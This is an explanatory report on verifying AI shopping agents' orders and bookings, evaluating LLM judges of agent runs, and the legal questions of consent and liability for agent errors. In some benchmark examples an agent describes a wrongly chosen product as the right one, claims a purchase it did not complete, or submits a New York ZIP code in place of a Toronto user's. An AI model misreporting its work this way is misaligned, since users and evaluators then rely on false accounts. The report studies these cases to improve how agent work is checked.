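Much of this time can pass before the user looks at the booking. If the agent books a flight at 10 p.m. and the user first opens the airline's email after work the next day, only a few hours remain. For a trip that leaves in less than a week, the federal rule may give no time, so the user would need to check the date and the name before the agent pays.

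According to Mint, hotels and car-rental companies are generally more flexible, except with prepaid reservations, which are often the cheapest. An agent looking for the lowest price is therefore likely to choose a booking that is hard to change. Bank transfers leave the least time to correct a mistake. An instant euro transfer must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, so a payer who notices the wrong name on the confirmation can only ask the bank to try to recover the money.

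## Comparing a confirmation with the instruction

Most of the wrong orders and bookings described so far would have left a trace in the confirmation, such as "size 8", a second bag or a date one week late. To recognise the trace as a mistake, someone has to compare the confirmation with the instruction. A systematic way to do this is to check the instruction's conditions one at a time, marking each "supported" if the confirmation shows that the order meets it, "contradicted" if the confirmation shows that the order fails it, and "not shown" if the confirmation leaves the question open.

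A reader who marks details missing from the confirmation as "not shown" knows which ones to look up elsewhere. If the only verdicts are "right" and "wrong", the reader has to either count missing details as right and overlook mistakes, or count them as wrong and cancel transactions needlessly.

### Writing the list of conditions

The user should write the list before the agent starts shopping. Someone who writes it afterwards, with the confirmation open, may leave out details that the confirmation doesn't mention. For instance, a traveller who reads "standard room" may decide that the type of bed was never very important. Writing the list early also exposes ambiguities while they are still easy to resolve. A traveller who asks for "a room for 3–5 April" may want to leave on the 5th or to sleep there that night, and the list has to make clear which.

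Each entry on the list should be something that a confirmation could contradict. "A good hotel" is too vague, but "at least four stars" is specific enough. The list also needs conditions that the user would not think to state, such as one room rather than two. For a shop order, the entry "nothing else in the basket" would catch extra items.

The instruction and the confirmation may also express the same value in different formats. A person reading a receipt from a British site would treat "3 Apr" and "03/04" as the same date. *WebArena Verified*, a revised version of a widely used benchmark for web agents, allows for such differences in its scoring. The original scoring often searched for a fixed piece of text, while the new scoring converts values to a standard format for their type before comparing them. For tasks that change something on the site, it also checks the stored data. With the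 one agent tested, the revision reduced false negatives, which are successes scored as failures, by about 11%.

### A hotel booking with three gaps

Suppose a user who plans to leave on 5 April tells an agent, "Book a refundable room with twin beds for two adults, 3–5 April, total under €300." The agent reports success and forwards the hotel's email: "Standard room. Arrival Saturday 3 April, departure Monday 5 April. Total €284 including taxes and fees."

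| Condition | What the confirmation shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nights of 3 and 4 April | Arrival 3 April, departure 5 April | Supported |
| Total under €300 | €284 including taxes and fees | Supported |
| Two adults | Nothing | Not shown |
| Twin beds | "Standard room" | Not shown |
| Refundable | Nothing | Not shown |

The booking may be exactly what the user wanted, but the hotel could have sent the same email for a non-refundable room with one double bed, booked for one guest. The hotel would write "standard room" for either type of bed, so those words do not change the odds that the beds are right.

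One contradicted condition is enough to show that an order is wrong, but to conclude that it is correct, the user needs support for every condition on the list. The confirmation for this booking contradicts none of the conditions but leaves out three details, so the user can't tell whether the booking is correct. Even if each missing detail is probably right, there can be a considerable risk that at least one is wrong. For example, if each of the three has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%.

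The user can look for the missing details in the booking record on the hotel's site. Suppose the record lists two adults and a rate called "Saver". This supports the number of guests, but if the hotel's terms rule out refunds for that rate, the booking contradicts the instruction. The user can then cancel or complain without checking the beds.

If the rate were "Flexible", with free cancellation until 1 April, only the bed type would remain unconfirmed. The hotel's description of a standard room might list "one double or two single beds", which wouldn't settle it. The user would then have to ask the hotel, unless another page specified the bed type for that booking.

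### Terms that the seller leaves open

Sometimes the seller does not publish the deciding detail. *Get In, Decide, Prove* looked for such gaps by comparing sellers' websites with a shopper's instruction before any purchase. It rated each condition as determinate if the seller's pages settled it either way, indeterminate if they left it open, and unknown if the assessor could not see the relevant page. "Determinate" therefore covers both "supported" and "contradicted".

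The study examined four large merchants in detail: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships equipment. Each received one instruction with seven conditions, including the total price and the refund terms. None of the four published enough to confirm that its offer met the instruction. The airline settled six of the seven conditions, but it promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page and stated on another that part of the fare was not refundable.

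The hotel showed a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates in the instruction. It also left its cancellation terms to the reservation confirmation, so a guest who needed a refundable room could not have checked whether the room was refundable before booking.

The resort did not state whether tax was extra, so the total was uncertain. But it stated its cancellation rule exactly, and the rule did not allow the free cancellation that the instruction required. An agent could therefore reject the offer without working out the total, just as the user in the example could reject the Saver rate without asking about the beds.

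One AI assistant helped write the judging rules and then gave all the verdicts on these four merchants. The researchers acknowledge that another reader could judge the airline's refund pages differently. They work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

In a larger test, a program applied fixed rules to the pages of 330 online shops. The instruction was to buy one item for delivery to a New York ZIP code, for at most 25% more than the displayed price. When the program fetched the pages without a browser, it could work out the total at only 18 shops. At 178 others, the pages left the total undetermined, because of tax at 137 shops and shipping at 41. At the remaining 134, the result was inconclusive, often because the program could not read the pages.

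The true number of shops with a clear total is probably higher than 18, because the program applied strict rules and sometimes misread a page. When another AI model rechecked 192 of the program's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with 85% of the "clear" verdicts but only 57% of the "unclear" ones.

A shop's confirmation usually fills this gap by showing the final total, and the user may still be able to cancel before dispatch. Hotel confirmations are harder to check because some hotels charge a city tax on arrival. Without the words "including taxes and fees" in the example email, the total would have been "not shown". The user had €16 left, so a tax of more than €4 per adult per night would have put the booking over budget. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging to advertise the total price, but it lets them leave out government charges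 until shortly before the customer agrees to pay.

At all four merchants, the only record of the terms shown before purchase would have been the agent's own. *Get In, Decide, Prove* treats a confirmation with the merchant's digital signature as stronger evidence, because the merchant could not later deny committing to its terms. The signature would not show that those terms matched the instruction. For example, a signed email with the words "standard room" would not specify the beds.

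### Asking whether the record supports success

Researchers who use a judge to score agents can ask it whether a run probably succeeded or whether the record supports success. To answer the first question, the judge has to guess about anything the record does not show. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* tested how much the choice of question affects the results.

*Same Executions, Different Gaps* took its runs from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 runs by four web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. Experts had labelled each run a success or failure. The paper used 300 tasks that both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had attempted. For each run, only the question put to the judges changed. They always saw the instruction, the agent's actions and reasoning, the page addresses, any errors and the final screenshot.

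With the model Astra as the judge, the results were:

| Question to the judge | Qwen's success rate | Claude's success rate | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run probably succeed? | 18.33% | 26.67% | 8.33 points |
| Does the record support success? | 13.17% | 14.50% | 1.33 points |

Claude stayed ahead but lost most of its lead, although neither agent had behaved differently. Many of the runs that had given Claude its lead looked successful but did not contain enough evidence to show that they were.

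This was the largest drop in the study. When Astra also saw up to two earlier screenshots, the lead fell by 3.67 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it fell by 1.17 points with the final screenshot alone and by 3.33 points with the earlier ones included. With Kimi K2.5, it fell by 2 points. In two of these comparisons, the uncertainty was large enough that the lead may have stayed the same or grown.

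The researchers then had Astra label each run as supported success, supported failure or unresolved. It labelled 13.0% of Qwen's runs as supported success, 74.3% as supported failure and 12.7% as unresolved. For Claude, the figures were 14.3%, 62.5% and 23.2%. A score with only two verdicts would have counted every unresolved run as a failure, which would have affected nearly twice as large a share of Claude's runs as of Qwen's.

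The stricter question did not necessarily make the measured lead more accurate. Claude was 10.67 points ahead by the experts' labels, which is closer to the lead from the judge's guesses than to the lead from its stricter verdicts, but only 0.67 points ahead by the benchmarks' automatic scores. A judge that requires evidence therefore measures how much the record can establish, which may be less than what the agent achieved. A user who cancelled every booking with a "not shown" verdict would cancel some good ones.

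Additional evidence can show that an order met a condition its confirmation left unresolved. In one example, the order was for a "Development Laptop (PC)" and the confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Astra first judged that Claude had probably succeeded and that Qwen had bought the wrong product, but it did not find enough evidence to certify either run. When the researchers added the product page connecting the two names, Astra judged that both had probably succeeded, but still certified neither. It certified both only after the researchers also supplied the configuration each agent had selected.

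The confirmation did not establish whether two of the conditions were met, and both needed evidence from elsewhere. The product page alone would have shown that the model was right, but not whether the agent had chosen the right options.

Another task was to open the page for the product in the second row and second column of a shop's display. Claude did so, but Qwen opened the second product in the first row. From the original records, Astra judged both runs probably successful but certified neither. The last page in each run accurately described a product but didn't show where it had been in the display. Once the researchers added the layout, Astra judged both runs correctly under either question.

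The researchers searched the archived records of 59 runs that had contributed to the drop in Claude's lead and found further evidence for or against the agent's success in 52 of them. This suggests that when a confirmation gets a "not shown" verdict, it is often worth checking the product page or order record.

The study also offers a method for comparing two agents when people can check only some of their runs. The reviewers check both agents on a random sample of 50 tasks, while a judge scores both agents on all 300. The judge's scores then help correct for a sample that happens to favour one agent:

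estimated lead = lead in the sample + weight × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead in the sample)

Suppose the reviewers find a lead of 12 points in their sample. The judge finds a lead of 10 points in the same sample but only 7 across all the tasks, so the sample probably favours the leader. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate falls to 12 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 10.5 points. The method calculates the weight from how well the judge's verdicts track the reviewers' in the sample.

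In repeated trials against the experts' labels, this method reduced the average squared error by 17% to 37% compared with the sample alone. It identified the better agent in about 48% to 62% of samples, compared with 41% without the judge. A company could use it to decide which of two shopping agents makes fewer mistakes, even if the judge is too unreliable to approve individual orders.

Both agents date from early 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current ones. Missing details depend less on the agent, because a confirmation that names only a Dell XPS 13 would omit the same details if a newer agent had placed the order.

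### Comparing the values that the agent submits

In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of vague confirmations by comparing the values in the agent's final request with those in a person's. A person first completed each task on the live website, and the researchers recorded the request that would have placed the order or sent the form. During the agent's run, software blocked the final request and saved its contents for the comparison.

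A judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the agent's values with the person's and read the record of the run. The values had to mean the same thing but did not have to be identical, and the agent could take a different route through the site. Such a comparison could settle some conditions that a confirmation email leaves open, because a hotel's form may send codes for the bed type and the rate even if the email mentions neither.

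The existence of a request does not establish that the agent completed the task. In one task, an agent had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the beauty shop Soko Glam. It added both to the cart and began entering the delivery address, but the run ended partway through the street name. The checkout page had already sent a request of the type the researchers were looking for, but the request contained no street address, city or phone number. A program that checked only whether such a request had appeared would have counted the purchase as a success, but the judge correctly marked the run as a failure.

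The agent handling the fast-food order on DoorDash treated it as correct. After adding the Big Mac and the McNuggets, it noted that "both items are correct" and went to the checkout. The instruction also required the fastest delivery, which the agent never finished selecting. Its statement about the food was reasonable but covered only two of the three conditions. The final request was also incomplete and would not have placed an order.

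The reference can also differ from what a real user would need. In another task, the agent had to get car insurance quotes through the site Insurify for a user in Toronto. When the site rejected the Canadian postal code, the agent entered 10001, a New York code, and the judge passed the run. The person who recorded the reference may have had to do the same, since the site serves only the United States, but a Toronto driver would have had little use for the quotes.

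Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. These figures overstate the judge's reliability because most runs failed, and the judge could agree with the reviewer by failing them too. The published percentages imply that the judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and the two disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed all 153 would have agreed with the reviewer on 91.5% of them.

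The judge did much better on Sonnet 4.6. By the same arithmetic, it passed 51 runs, and the reviewer agreed with 47 of those passes (92%). The judge ran on the same model as this agent, so its verdicts were not fully independent, although the reviewer's were. The two results suggest that a judge given a reference and a full record is still not reliable for every agent.

### How well people notice wrong details

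Comparing a confirmation with the instruction works only if the user notices what is wrong. Voting experiments are useful evidence here because voters do a similar task when they check a summary of their choices. Everett (2007), in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines*, had people vote on an electronic machine and altered the review screen they saw before casting their ballots. In one study, the screen left out whole contests or included extra ones. In another, it showed candidates the voter had not chosen. More than 60% of the participants did not notice.

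*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) similarly reports that a third to a half of participants in such experiments noticed the errors. It also points out that most participants were voting for made-up names from a printed sheet. A change from one meaningless name to another may be easier to miss than a change to something the person cares about.

These rates include people who never looked at the summary. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) separates whether voters can detect changes from whether they check at all. Ballot marking devices (BMDs) print a paper ballot after the voter makes choices on a screen. Among voters in the study who inspected their printed ballots, 76% noticed the changes. If only half of all voters looked and 76% of those noticed, the overall rate would be 38%, which is close to Everett's result.

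Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, then tested how well people find errors when they do check. They gave 64 participants a list of candidates to vote for on a touchscreen. Each participant pressed "Print" and received a ballot that the researchers had prepared in advance with at least one wrong candidate. Half the ballots had 5 contests, with one or two changes, and half had 40 contests, with one or ten changes. The researchers asked the participants to circle any errors and let them keep their lists.

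Across 1,440 contests, the participants' only mistakes were missing three changes and marking one correct entry as wrong. If the researchers divided the participants evenly between the conditions, there were 224 changes, and the participants found almost 99% of them. The length and layout of the ballot had no detectable effect on accuracy. Checking took an average of 57 seconds for 5 contests and 226 seconds for 40.

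The contrast with the earlier results suggests that most people can make the comparison but often do not unless asked. Kortum and colleagues criticize earlier research, including a 2020 study of printed ballots led by Bernhard, for counting every participant whether or not they had looked. However, their own participants had unusually good conditions, since they knew there might be errors, had been told to look for them, and had the correct answers in front of them.

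A receipt has some advantages over these ballots because it usually has fewer entries and the user chose the goods or travel dates themselves. If checking five conditions takes about as long as checking five contests, a user could do it in under a minute. The list of conditions would serve the same purpose as the participants' list of candidates, which is another reason to write it before the purchase.

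In other respects, a receipt is harder to check. The voters only had to check whether two names matched, while a shopper may have to work out whether a Dell XPS 13 is a development laptop. Every contest in the 2022 experiment appeared on the printed ballot, but a confirmation may omit one of the user's conditions. Everett's participants often overlooked missing contests, so a user may well overlook a missing refund term.

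Results from one medium may also not hold for another. Center for Civic Design's *Voter Review and Verification of Ballots* (2020) questions whether studies of review screens and of paper ballots are comparable, and a confirmation email read on a phone differs from both. None of these experiments measured how often people notice mistakes in a receipt. People who use an agent to save time may also be less inclined to check than voters in a study.

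More frequent checks may not solve the problem. *Alternative Review Screen Design for Electronic Voting Systems* compared reviewing the ballot once at the end, confirming each choice as the voter made it, and doing both. All three were about equally effective, and the single review was the quickest. For purchases, this suggests that one careful comparison with a list may be as useful as approving each step.

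### Leaving the comparison to the agent

The agent already has both the instruction and the confirmation email, so it could compare them in seconds. This would catch many slips. An agent that put the same bag in the cart twice, or clicked the right day in the wrong month, could notice the error when it read the email. It could also list the conditions in the instruction that the email does not settle.

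The agent is much less likely to find a mistake that came from misreading the instruction. If it thought "size 9" meant a British size when the user meant an American one, it will probably read the instruction the same way again and find that the order matches. The second reading adds little evidence that the order is correct because it depends on the same assumption as the first.

Even a separate judge can accept an agent's misreading. Lù and colleagues found that Qwen opened the product in the wrong row but described it in its reasoning as being in the right position. A judge that could not see the page relied on this description and marked the run as successful.

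A judge can also miss a difference that is clear from the agent's own words. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found Cocoa Puffs and told the user it had added them to the cart. The GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. A list that began with "the shop has recorded an order" would have made this mistake easier to catch.

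Such errors were common. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges against the experts' labels. Of the runs passed by the most precise judge, 69.8% had succeeded. The benchmarks' own scoring rules did better on this measure, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs.

The judges were especially poor at spotting unwanted side effects, such as buying extra products. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, only about 7% of the runs it flagged for side effects had any, and it missed between 24% and 68% of the real cases, depending on the input it was given. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, but the results for GPT-5.4 in ClawBench are a reason not to assume so.

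A hypothetical example shows why the source of the error matters. Suppose 150 orders are wrong, 90 because the agent misread the instruction and 60 because of slips on the website. If the agent's own check catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, it finds 54 + 9 = 63 errors and misses 87. A more independent check that also catches 90% of the slips but 60% of the misreadings would find 54 + 54 = 108 and miss 42.

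To make a check more independent, a company could give another model the user's original words and the seller's confirmation, but not the agent's account of what it did. Advani's judges did somewhat better without the agent's final message, which supports this approach. The checker should still be able to open the order record and the product page, as the laptop case shows. Using a different model may also help, but no model can determine which Friday the user meant by "next Friday" if the instruction doesn't make that clear.

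The user can also make the comparison easier to check by asking the agent to copy the relevant words from the confirmation next to each condition. For the hotel booking, the agent could copy the dates and the total, but it would have nothing to copy for the beds, the refund or the number of guests. If it wrote "twin beds" anyway, the user could search the hotel's email and find that those words were not there.

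## What a confirmation proves about consent, and who pays for a wrong order

A user who finds "size 8" on a receipt for shoes that should have been size 9 has proof of a mistake, but not necessarily a right to a refund. The seller sent what the order record specified, and the bank paid the sum the seller requested. Whether either must return the money depends partly on whether the user consented to the order, and "consent" can mean several things.

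### Intending an order and authorising an agent

A user intends an order if it is the one they wanted. A user authorises an agent by giving it permission to order for them, usually within limits. Lawyers call this actual authority. A law or contract may also allow a seller or bank to treat an order as authorised even if the agent exceeded its permission. One basis for this is apparent authority, which arises when a person's own conduct leads the seller to believe somebody is acting for them.

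| What happened | Did the user intend the order? | Did the agent have permission? | Can the seller or bank treat it as authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent bought size 9, as asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent bought size 8 instead | No | Probably not | Usually |
| The agent bought a flight that meets every stated condition but has an unworkable connection | No | Disputed | Usually |
| A thief used a stolen card | No | No | Usually not |

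In the second row, the user has given the agent a login and a card and told it to buy one pair in size 9. The instruction doesn't permit size 8. But the shop sees a customer's account, a valid card and an ordinary order, and has no sign that the agent has exceeded its limits.

In an example from a legal alert on the law news site Mondaq, an agent books a flight with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck their bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, while the company behind the agent could reply that the booking followed the instruction. According to the alert, existing US law does not settle such disputes. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

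A confirmation could look the same in all four cases. It is evidence that somebody with access to the account or card placed an order, but not that the user wanted it. The user's original instruction or a record of the user approving the purchase is better evidence of consent. An approval covers only what the user saw. If the agent asked "Buy the black running shoes for $89?" and the user agreed, the record is evidence of consent to the colour and the price but not to the size.

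### Debit cards, transfers and credit cards in the United States

Regulation E, the US federal rule on debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. Under its definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised only if another person started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices.

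A user who gives an agent a debit card therefore has little protection under Regulation E if the agent buys the wrong thing. According to the Mondaq alert, the law presumes the transfer was authorised even if the agent went beyond what the user intended. Telling the bank the next day can protect the user against later transfers but does not undo the purchase of the shoes.

The regulation refers to a "person", and an AI agent is not legally a person. This probably does not help the user, because a court could treat the agent as a tool and find that the user made the transfer. According to the alert, the legal position between users and banks is largely settled, but according to an earlier article on Mondaq, courts have yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

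Wire transfers and business payments fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to the CFPB commentary, whether they had it depends on state or other applicable law. A user who stores a card with an agent and lets it shop has probably created at least apparent authority. The $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges would then not apply.

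Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute some authorised charges, including those for goods or services "not accepted" by the consumer or "not delivered" as agreed (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The consumer does not have to complain to the merchant first, according to the CFPB, but must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

This right clearly helps if the shop made the mistake. The official commentary's examples include delivering the wrong quantity or to the wrong place. If the order record shows size 9 and the shop sends size 8, the goods are not as agreed. But if the agent ordered size 8 and the shop sent it, the shop has delivered what the contract required. The user could refuse the parcel and argue that they never accepted the goods, but this claim is weaker because the shoes match the order.

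The Mondaq alert nevertheless predicts that credit card users will find it easier than debit card users to back out of a purchase in these disputes. It also warns of "buyer's remorse", where customers who simply dislike the agent's choice describe it as a delivery failure. If the card issuer sides with the customer, it reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor.

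Another provision, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), applies when a merchant fails to resolve a dispute over a credit card purchase. The cardholder can raise with the card issuer most of their claims against the merchant, and can withhold the unpaid part of the disputed amount. But the cardholder needs a valid claim against the merchant, which is hard to establish if the merchant filled the order as submitted.

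Kiplinger compares using an agent to giving another person a credit card, where the bank holds the cardholder responsible for that person's mistakes. It recommends a separate account with a limited balance for the agent. This limits how much the user can lose but does not make a wrong order less likely.

### Undoing the contract with the seller

Payment rules determine whether a bank must return money, while contract law determines whether the buyer is bound by the purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the transaction. The buyer therefore cannot escape the contract just by showing that they never saw the order page.

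Section 10 of the UETA gives individuals a limited right to undo mistakes. It applies when a person makes an error while dealing with the other side's automated system, such as ordering 11 pairs of shoes instead of one. The person can avoid the effect of the error if:

- the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it
- they promptly told the seller about the error and that they did not intend to be bound
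- they took reasonable steps to return the goods, following the seller's reasonable instructions
- they had not used the goods or received any other benefit from them

It is uncertain whether this rule covers an error by a web agent. The rule refers to an error "made by the individual", and a seller could argue that the agent made it. The user could answer that if the agent's clicks count as the user's in forming the contract, its mistakes should too. That seems fair, but the drafters wrote the rule in 1999 for people using websites themselves.

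The review page is a bigger obstacle, because it gives the buyer an opportunity to correct errors. The shop provided that page, though a user could object that only the agent saw it. Section 10 is therefore most likely to help when a single click places the order without a review page, and the user reports the mistake promptly and returns the shoes unworn.

Sellers can't remove this right in their terms. If it doesn't apply, the user may still rely on the general law of mistake, but courts are usually reluctant to release a buyer from an error that the seller had no reason to notice. An order for 800 pairs might give the seller reason to suspect a mistake, but an order for size 8 wouldn't.

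Consumers in the European Union have a much simpler remedy: the 14-day right of withdrawal under the Consumer Rights Directive. The period runs from delivery, and they need not give a reason, so they do not have to prove what the agent misunderstood. After withdrawing, they have another 14 days to send the goods back. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but not the extra cost of a faster option. The buyer usually pays for the return.

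Suppose an agent buys the wrong shoes for €90 and chooses express delivery for €12 instead of standard delivery for €5. The seller has to refund €95. If the user pays €6 to return the shoes, they lose €13 in total. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their sites, which makes it easier to withdraw from a mistaken order in time.

The right of withdrawal excludes goods made to the buyer's specifications, as well as hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for a specific date or period. It also doesn't apply to plane and train tickets, because the directive exempts passenger transport from most of its provisions. An EU traveller whose ticket has the wrong date therefore depends on the fare conditions or the airline's goodwill, while a US traveller may be covered by the 24-hour rule.

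Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that somebody used the card or account is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. A shop's confirmation contains even less information about who approved the payment.

Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in Britain, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. It is unclear whether chargebacks and Section 75, which makes card issuers share liability for many credit card purchases, would cover purchases made within an AI platform. But when a retailer uses an AI agent, the Competition and Markets Authority holds the retailer responsible for the agent's breaches of consumer law, even if another company designed the agent.

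### Target's terms

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (version dated 22 March 2026) treat purchases by an agent the user has authorised as "transactions authorized by you". The user must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside the permissions they approved. Target does not promise that an agent will act exactly as the user intends.

These terms do not make the user responsible for every mistake. They refer to actions "within the scope of your approved permissions", and Target agrees to consider those permissions, other evidence of authorisation and the applicable law in a dispute. But permission to "place orders" is much broader than an instruction to buy size 9. If the account settings record only the general permission, an order for size 8 falls within it.

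The section on agents in Target's terms covers only agents that both the user and Target have approved, and Target prohibits customers from using any others to buy on its site. Customers who do so anyway are still responsible under the terms for all activity under their account or password, so using an unapproved agent would not make a wrong order easier to dispute.

A purchase that Target treats as authorised may still be returnable. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that a spokesperson said products bought through Google's Gemini remain eligible for returns and exchanges under the normal policy. A customer who returns an unworn pair of shoes may lose only some time. The terms matter more when the item is not returnable or the return period has passed.

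According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, Target revised its terms again on 10 June, including provisions on disputes and account management. Target does not apply changes retroactively to a customer's earlier use of the site, so a customer with a dispute needs the version that was in force on the date of the order.

### American Express and its cover for agent errors

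American Express, by contrast, has offered to cover some agents' mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported the plan on 14 April, along with tools for developers of shopping agents. The company's page, *The next generation of commerce*, describes the cover as a future offer, with full terms to follow.

The outline terms apply to US credit cards issued by American Express. The agent must be registered with the company, use its developer tools and send it a statement of the purchase the cardholder wanted and authenticated. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, the company's head of innovation gave the example of a customer who wants a flight once the price drops below a certain amount. American Express stores this intent and uses it when deciding whether to approve the payment.

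If the purchase then deviates from the stored intent, the cover can include the full price and other reasonable costs caused directly by the error. The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant where possible. This requirement is stricter than the Regulation Z procedure for disputing a charge, but the new cover would add to the usual dispute rights.

For the running shoes, whether American Express could verify a mistake would depend largely on how the agent recorded the request. If the agent sent "black running shoes, size 9, under $100", American Express could verify that an order for size 8 was an error. If the agent left out the size, the same order would match the stored intent even though the agent had misunderstood the customer.

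American Express may also reject claims when the request was subjective, such as for the "best" product or something "really nice". Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a "quiet hotel room under $250" that is next to a busy street. The cover is meant for authorised but unintended purchases like this one, but a claim based on the word "quiet" might fail, while a claim over a room costing $270 would be much clearer.

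American Express's page still describes its protection against incorrect purchases by AI as planned, although Kiplinger describes the company as the only credit card provider that protects customers this way. The protection requires agents to be registered, and as of 14 April 2026, American Express had not finished the technical specifications for registering them.

### When a confirmed booking breaks the seller's rules

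United's ban on agents it has not authorised, announced on 11 November 2026, creates the opposite problem to the wrong shoes. A passenger can authorise an agent to book a particular flight and receive a ticket with every detail right, but United can still cancel it because the agent lacked the airline's authorisation.

Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* describes changes to United's website terms and its contract of carriage, the agreement between the airline and its passengers. Rule 6.J.6 of the contract prohibits using an AI agent to make, modify or service a ticket. Rule 5.H lists bookings made this way among those United will cancel without notice. The ban applies even if a person supervises the agent and approves its actions, and it extends to bookings through travel agencies.

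Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, points out that United has the right to cancel bookings but has not necessarily cancelled every affected reservation. United won't cancel bookings made before 11 November just because an agent was involved, though it recommends checking them for accuracy. The Austrian site news.at, in *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*, adds that United reserves the right to penalise prohibited booking practices, including by cancelling a passenger's frequent-flyer miles.

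United has not explained how it detects agents, so it is unclear how consistently it will enforce the ban. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* cites a report that the airline has detected relatively few bookings by agents so far. For now, passengers can't assume that a confirmed ticket is safe just because United did not object when the agent bought it.

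United cites the security of customers' accounts as well as the risk of unintended purchases. An aviation analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* also sees a commercial motive, saying United does not want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers. According to Scripps News' *United Airlines blocks AI assistants from booking flights*, the airline has promised guidance on where to get help after an agent does something unintended.

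Other airlines have different rules. Travel Noire reports that Delta allows properly authenticated AI tools to complete some bookings but holds customers responsible for authorising them. American Airlines allows some tools to help with ticket purchases but blocks automated traffic it considers harmful. A booking that breaks United's contract might be acceptable elsewhere, and the confirmations could look much the same.

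### What a mandate records

Ordinary confirmations contain little evidence of what the user authorised. Payment companies are trying to provide that evidence with mandates, which are records of the user's authorisation. One system for creating them is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. The following steps describe its first published version, and later versions may divide or name the records differently.

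If the user is present for the purchase, the process works as follows:

1. The user asks for something, and the agent finds a product and requests a cart from the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the cart digitally. The signature commits the merchant to the listed items and price for a limited time.
3. The user sees the final cart and approves it. Their device signs the approval with a secret key, linking it to that cart and the payment details. AP2 calls the cart record a Cart Mandate.
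4. The agent passes on a separate Payment Mandate, which tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A digital signature is a code calculated from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing even one character of the document makes the check fail. If the agent changes size 9 to size 8 after the user has signed the cart, the signature will no longer match.

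To let the agent buy something later without asking again, the user signs an Intent Mandate. It contains a plain-language description of the request, which the agent writes and the user confirms. It can also limit the merchants or products, require that the purchase be refundable and set an expiry date. The agent can then buy within these limits, but a merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and approve the cart.

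For the shoes, the Intent Mandate might read "one pair of black running shoes, US women's size 9, at most $100 including delivery". If the agent buys size 8, anyone with the mandate and the order can show that the agent exceeded its authority.

### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents

The card networks' systems focus more on who the agent is and what it may spend. According to the later Mondaq alert, Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it and keep detailed records of each transaction. The earlier Mondaq article describes Visa's Trusted Agent Framework as a set of digital credentials that can help merchants and payment companies tell trusted agents from unknown bots.

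Mastercard issues Agentic Tokens, which link a particular agent to a particular user and replace the card number, so the agent can pay without seeing it. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, says certified agents are expected to browse, validate intent and complete purchases through purpose-built interfaces rather than the ordinary website.

A token shows which agent paid and for whom, but not, by itself, what the user wanted. Mastercard's separate Verifiable Intent system compares a transaction with the user's authorisation, as it did in the Travelport flight demonstration. Colhoun notes that Travelport did not say when the system would be commercially available.

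### What mandates can and cannot settle

Mandates help mainly by making some disputes much easier to resolve. Without one, the user may claim to have asked for size 9 while the agent's company claims it was size 8. A signed record can settle this without anyone having to trust the agent's later account. It can also let the seller refuse an order that doesn't match it.

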